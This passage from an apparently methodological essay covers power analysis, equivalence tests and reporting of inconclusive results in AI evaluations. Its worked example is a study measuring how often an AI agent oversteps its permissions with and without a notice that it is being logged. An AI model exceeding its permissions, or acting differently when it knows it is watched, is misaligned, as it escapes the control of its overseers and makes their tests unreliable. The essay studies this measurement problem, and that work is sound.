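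Defenders reply that an imprecise estimate is better than none, and that the first observations add the most information. In the logging study, the 90% interval extends 9.5 points either side of the estimate, and a second 60 tasks would reduce that by less than 3 points. Pooling several small studies can also give the precision of a large one. Lakens notes in *Equivalence tests* that for very narrow margins, usually only a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, has enough power.

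The case for combining studies depends on how similar they are. If 12 teams each tested the same notice on the same agent with a different set of 60 tasks, they would have 720 tasks, enough to test a 5-point margin. If they used different agents, and the true effects varied between agents with a standard deviation of 3 points, it would take about 15 studies to test that margin for the average effect. The teams would also need to define violations the same way and share their results for each task.

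Combining studies also requires all the results to be available. If the true effect were 5 points and teams published only significant results, the combined estimate would be around 14 points, however many studies it included. Registration helps because other researchers can find out that a study exists and ask for its data.

The objection about patients mostly doesn't apply when the subjects are language models, and runs can be very cheap. Chun and Elkins paid $5.35 for the 16,564 responses in their main experiment, although agents that work on long tasks cost far more. The remaining objections concern how people select and use the results. A small study therefore seems worth running if the team commits to publishing it whatever the result, reports an estimate and interval without claiming that the effect is above or below the threshold, and does not base a decision on a difference the study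 can't measure. A team that must decide soon whether a difference reaches 5 points can't get a yes-or-no answer from 60 tasks.

### A decision procedure

Before the first run, a team can work through these steps and stop as soon as one of them solves the problem:

1. Calculate how many tasks the study needs to detect a difference as large as the threshold and to rule one out. If the team has enough for both, run the study as planned.
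2. Check whether the decision really depends on the answer. If the team can make its tests match the deployment, it may not need the study.
3. Improve the design. Pair the conditions, drop secondary comparisons and add distinct tasks, with a registered rule for adjusting the sample to the discordant share.
4. Pool across models or scenarios only if the decision depends on the average.
5. Look for a related decision with a larger threshold that the sample can test. Write down the reason for that threshold without mentioning the sample size.
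6. If none of this works, either register the study as estimation and share the data whatever they show, or spend the money on something else.

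## Reporting the result and checking someone else's

Suppose the team testing the logging notice can't run more than 60 tasks. It registers the study as it stands, warns that the result will probably be inconclusive, and runs it. The agent oversteps its permissions on 13 tasks with the notice and on 11 without it. Twelve tasks are discordant. The agent oversteps only with the notice on 7, and only without it on 5.

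### One result, reported twice

Here is the wrong way to report it:

> We found no effect of logging (21.7% of tasks against 18.3%, p = 0.77). The agent behaves the same way whether or not it is told about the logging, so tests that include the notice predict the engineers' workload.

The figures are right, but they don't support the second sentence. The data are compatible with no difference, and also with a rise of 12 points. A correct report takes more words:

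> On 60 tasks, the agent overstepped its permissions 13 times with the logging notice and 11 times without it, a difference of 3.3 percentage points (90% interval −6.1 to 12.8, 95% interval −8.0 to 14.6, exact test p = 0.77). We registered 5 points as the smallest difference that matters. The 90% interval includes both −5 and 5, so the registered verdict is "inconclusive", and we do not describe the notice as harmless. The independent units are the 60 tasks, and the two conditions gave different outcomes on 12 of them. A study of this size has 80% power only for differences of about 16 points or more. We departed from the plan once, when we restored a file missing from two tasks and repeated both pairs of runs. The verdict is the same without those tasks.

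Reporting the intervals, and not just "no effect was found", lets readers work out what the result means for their own decisions. For this team, tests that include the notice could overstate the monthly workload by about 260 hours or understate it by about 120. Another company with 300 spare hours a month would have a threshold of 15 points, and could conclude from the same 90% interval that the difference is negligible for its purposes.

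The report should give the MDE calculated from the observed share of discordant tasks. The team correctly forecast that 20% of tasks would be discordant. If 24 tasks had been discordant instead of 12, the MDE would have been about 23 points. Readers need the MDE to judge the design, and the interval to see which differences the data rule out.

### Words for an undecided result

People often remember a study's verdict and forget its interval, so the verdict should be hard to mistake for evidence of no effect. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) registered a fixed word for each possible outcome. It tests whether language models draw the wrong lesson from bad luck. In each of 256 invented situations, an agent uses the more reliable of two tools, which happens to fail. A model writes a lesson from this for future runs. A fresh session of the same model then reads the lesson, along with both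 tools' full records, and chooses a tool for the next run.

The main measure is how much more often the lesson leads models to choose the worse tool after a failure, compared with an irrelevant note and with what happens after a success. A second measure covers the opposite case, in which the worse tool succeeds by luck. Nakayashiki applied both measures to 11 models and to their average, which gives 24 verdicts.

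| Registered word | Meaning | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Luck-carrying | The lesson pushes the model towards the worse tool, and two supporting comparisons agree | 7 |
| Outcome-dependent | The main effect is present, but a supporting comparison is unclear | 0 |
| Bounded below 0.10 | The data rule out an effect of 10 percentage points or more | 17 |
| Unresolved | None of the above | 0 |

"Bounded below 0.10" is better than "no effect" because it includes the bound, so readers can see that an effect of 8 points might remain. Nakayashiki points out that a bounded effect is not necessarily zero. But the phrase covers two different situations. Claude Opus 5.5 never chose the worse tool in the runs behind the main measure. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the estimated effect was 4.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 7.5, and for GPT-6 Luna it was 3.1 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 5.3. Past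 luck probably does have some effect on these two models' next decisions.

A reader with a 5-point threshold would have to reclassify some of these results. The Claude Haiku 5.5 result would become inconclusive. The GPT-6 Luna result would depend on which interval the reader uses, because its 95% interval crosses 5 points while a 90% interval from the same standard error would end at about 4.9. If a report gives only one of these intervals, readers have to calculate the other themselves.

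Nakayashiki also reports a deviation from the plan, which required a second, independent version of the analysis to confirm the results before any reporting. The first tables were produced before that check, so every report file was regenerated after it. The check found no disagreement in 3,480 numbers.

A more important disclosure concerns one answer from Claude Haiku 5.5, which named one tool but gave a reason for choosing the other. The registered rule counts the named tool, and under that rule the model's effect narrowly failed the test (p = 0.051). It would have passed if the rule had counted the reason. Nakayashiki kept the registered verdict and told readers that it depended on how that answer was scored.

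Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, calls results that detect nothing and rule out little "inconclusive nulls". The study scores how closely a model's choices follow expected utility, which means choosing the option with the best average outcome given the model's own beliefs and values, and tests whether the score falls as the temperature rises. Of the four combinations of model and task, the two with GPT-4o showed a fall, and the two with Claude 3.5 Sonnet were inconclusive nulls. For the Claude results, Helzner writes that the study "does not detect" a pattern and explicitly avoids claiming that none exists.

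On the insurance task, Claude's score fell by 2.9 for each unit of temperature, with a 90% interval from a fall of 42.9 to a rise of 30.8. GPT-4o's fell by 24.6. Helzner gives the MDE for Claude as about 36, so the study could easily have missed a response as strong as GPT-4o's. Comparing the MDE with GPT-4o's result is more informative than comparing it with Claude's own estimate, because GPT-4o's result gives some idea of how large an effect might be.

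The design is weaker than the figure of 36 makes it look. Judging by the width of the interval, 36 is 1.645 standard errors, so the study would detect a true slope that large about half the time. The true slope would have to be about 55 for the study to have 80% power, and the average score was 67.5. Helzner calculated an MDE for only one of the two Claude results and rightly did not apply it to the other.

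Some studies compare their results with random variation instead of a threshold. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, study simulated users, language models that play the human in tests of companion chatbots. Their simulated user reveals personal details only after the chatbot earns its trust. They tested 12 chatbots with 100 personas in seven environments. One environment repeated the original with a new random seed to show how much results vary by chance.

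When Liu and colleagues removed the persona-specific disclosure rules from the simulator's training data, the ranking of the chatbots changed more than it had in the repeat. The individual scores showed "no detectable change". That wording is accurate and better than "no change", but readers also need to know how large a change would matter.

### How the threshold changes a verdict

*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that tests medical hypotheses on collections of scans and patient records. The system labels results using a mechanical rule, without relying on the agents' judgement. The paper also introduces a benchmark of 64 hypotheses with known answers.

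| Label | Rule | Hypotheses of this kind in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Significant, in the predicted direction | 37 |
| Refuted | Not significant, with at least 80% power at the SESOI, or significant in the opposite direction | 16 |
| Underpowered | Not significant, with less than 80% power at the SESOI | 6 |
| Invalid | The data can't test the hypothesis, or the analysis failed | 5 |

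The "underpowered" label prevents the common mistake of treating a non-significant result as a refutation. For example, one hypothesis compares 13 patients who have a certain genetic change with 86 who don't, and the study has only 38% power to detect an effect the size of the SESOI. A system that called every non-significant result "refuted" would be wrong about this one, but a benchmark with only yes-or-no answers would mark it correct.

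The SESOI affects the label only through power, and power matters only when the result is not significant. Changing the SESOI can therefore move a label between "refuted" and "underpowered", but never to or from "supported". Stoffl and colleagues give an example comparing 30 patients who have an enlarged, weakened heart with 30 healthy people. The power is 48% at a SESOI of 0.5 standard deviations, which the agents used for planning, and 86% at 0.8, which the benchmark used for scoring. A non-significant result would have been "underpowered" at 0.5 and "refuted" at 0.8. The groups actually differed by about 6 standard deviations, so the hypothesis was supported at either SESOI.

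A more serious weakness is that the rule's "refuted" verdict requires a non-significant result and adequate power, but not an equivalence test. This is much like the old practice in drug research that Schuirmann compared with two one-sided tests. Suppose the logging team had run 630 tasks, enough for 80% power at 5 points, and 126 were discordant, 73 in one direction and 53 in the other. The difference of 3.2 points is not significant (p is about 0.09), so a 5-point effect would count as refuted under the VERITAS rule. But the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 6.1 points, so a 5-point effect is still quite plausible.

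If the true effect is exactly 5 points and the power is 80%, this rule will wrongly return "refuted" in 20% of studies. An equivalence test would make that mistake in at most 5%. The rule can also return "supported" for an effect far below the SESOI if the study is large.

### Power calculated from the observed effect

Stoffl and colleagues at least calculate power at a threshold. Some researchers instead calculate it after the study, by assuming that the true effect equals the one they observed. This "observed power" adds no information about a null result because it is only the p-value in another form. John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey called such calculations a "pervasive fallacy" in the title of a 2001 article, *The Abuse of Power*.

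The reason is visible in the formula. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the p-value depends only on the estimate divided by its standard error. If the true effect is set equal to the estimate, power depends on that same ratio and nothing else. Each p-value therefore corresponds to a single value of observed power:

| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
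| 0.50 | 10% |

Every non-significant result has observed power of about 50% or less, whether the study had 60 tasks or 60,000. A researcher who explains a null result by pointing to low observed power is only repeating that the result was not significant.

Observed power also misleads when people use it to compare null results. A null result with 45% observed power has a smaller p-value than one with 10%, so its data fit the hypothesis of no effect less well, even though the higher power seems to make it more trustworthy.

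For the logging study, observed power would be about 9%. It would be 5% if the same 60 tasks had shown no difference, and 43% if they had shown a difference of 10 points. The design is the same in all three cases, so the minimum detectable effect (MDE) stays at 16 points.

### An equivalence test on three averages

A test can pass its margin and still be weak evidence on the question readers care about. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested how well language models keep track of a long series of exact steps, mainly using a puzzle in which the model rearranges a list by swapping neighbouring items. They argue that models fail on long puzzles because of how they are built, not because they prefer short answers. One piece of evidence is that asking models to reason at greater length raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points across twelve models.

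Guo and colleagues tested whether this gain was equivalent to zero within a margin of 5 points. They had 5,000 puzzles per condition, about 3,500 of them in the long group that the main results cover. But the test used only the average accuracy of each run, and there were three runs under each instruction, so it had three pairs of numbers.

For GPT-4o the gain was 0.8 points with a p-value of 0.38, which implies a 90% interval from about −1.3 to 2.9. The arithmetic is sound, since that interval is well inside the margin, but the interval reflects only differences between repeated runs. The temperature was zero, which makes a model choose its most likely output each time, and Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the servers and graphics processors. Strictly, the test supports only the claim that the average gain would stay below 5 points if someone repeated the experiment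 with the same puzzles on similar hardware. It does not account for how the gain might differ on other puzzles.

The differences between runs are also surprisingly large. GPT-4o's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the three runs. If each of its 3,500 answers per run had been independently right or wrong, with the same overall accuracy, the standard deviation would have been only about 0.8 points. The other models show similar spreads, so something probably shifted many answers together within a run. Three averages are too few to investigate this.

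The best test would compare the two instructions puzzle by puzzle, as in the logging study. Guo and colleagues could not run this test because they kept the outcomes for each condition but did not link them across conditions, so they call the equivalence claim "suggestive".

The claim is probably still true. Treating the two sets of answers as separate samples of 3,500 puzzles gives a standard error of about 1.1 points and a 90% interval from about −1.0 to 2.6. Shifts between whole runs would widen the interval somewhat, but its upper end is well below 5. The researchers had enough data for a convincing test but used the wrong unit of analysis.

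The margin also matches the theories poorly. Guo and colleagues expected a gain of more than 10 points if models merely preferred short answers, and less than 2 points if their own explanation was right. A 5-point margin can rule out the first prediction but can't confirm the second, because gains between 2 and 5 points would also fall within it. Both intervals above extend past 2 points.

### A reviewer's checklist

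A reviewer can work through these questions by comparing the report with the registration. The first problem they find is often enough to show where the conclusion is weaker than it sounds.

| Question | Sign that the answer is bad |
|---|---|
| 1. Why is this the smallest difference that matters? | The report gives a number without a reason, or the reason is the sample size. |
| 2. Can an outsider confirm that the threshold came before the results? | The only evidence is a date that the team could have changed. |
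| 3. How many independent units are there? | The report counts runs or calls but not tasks. |
| 4. What changed between repeats? | Only the random seed or the server changed, but the conclusion is about tasks in general. |
| 5. What is the MDE, and how does it compare with the SESOI? | The MDE is missing, comes from the observed effect, or is several times the SESOI without comment. |
| 6. Could any plausible result have satisfied the registered rule? | The smallest possible p-value is above the cut-off, or the interval would be wider than the margin even with no observed difference. |
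| 7. What supports a claim of no meaningful difference? | The only support is p > 0.05, with or without a statement about power. |
| 8. Where do the 90% and 95% intervals lie relative to the SESOI? | The report compares its intervals only with zero, or gives no intervals. |
| 9. Does the abstract use the registered verdict? | The results section has "inconclusive" and the abstract has "no effect". |
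| 10. What differs from the registration, and does the verdict survive? | The report lists no deviations, but the model, sample size or scoring rule has changed. |
| 11. How close is the result to a boundary? | One task, one answer or a slightly different margin would reverse the verdict, and the report doesn't mention it. |
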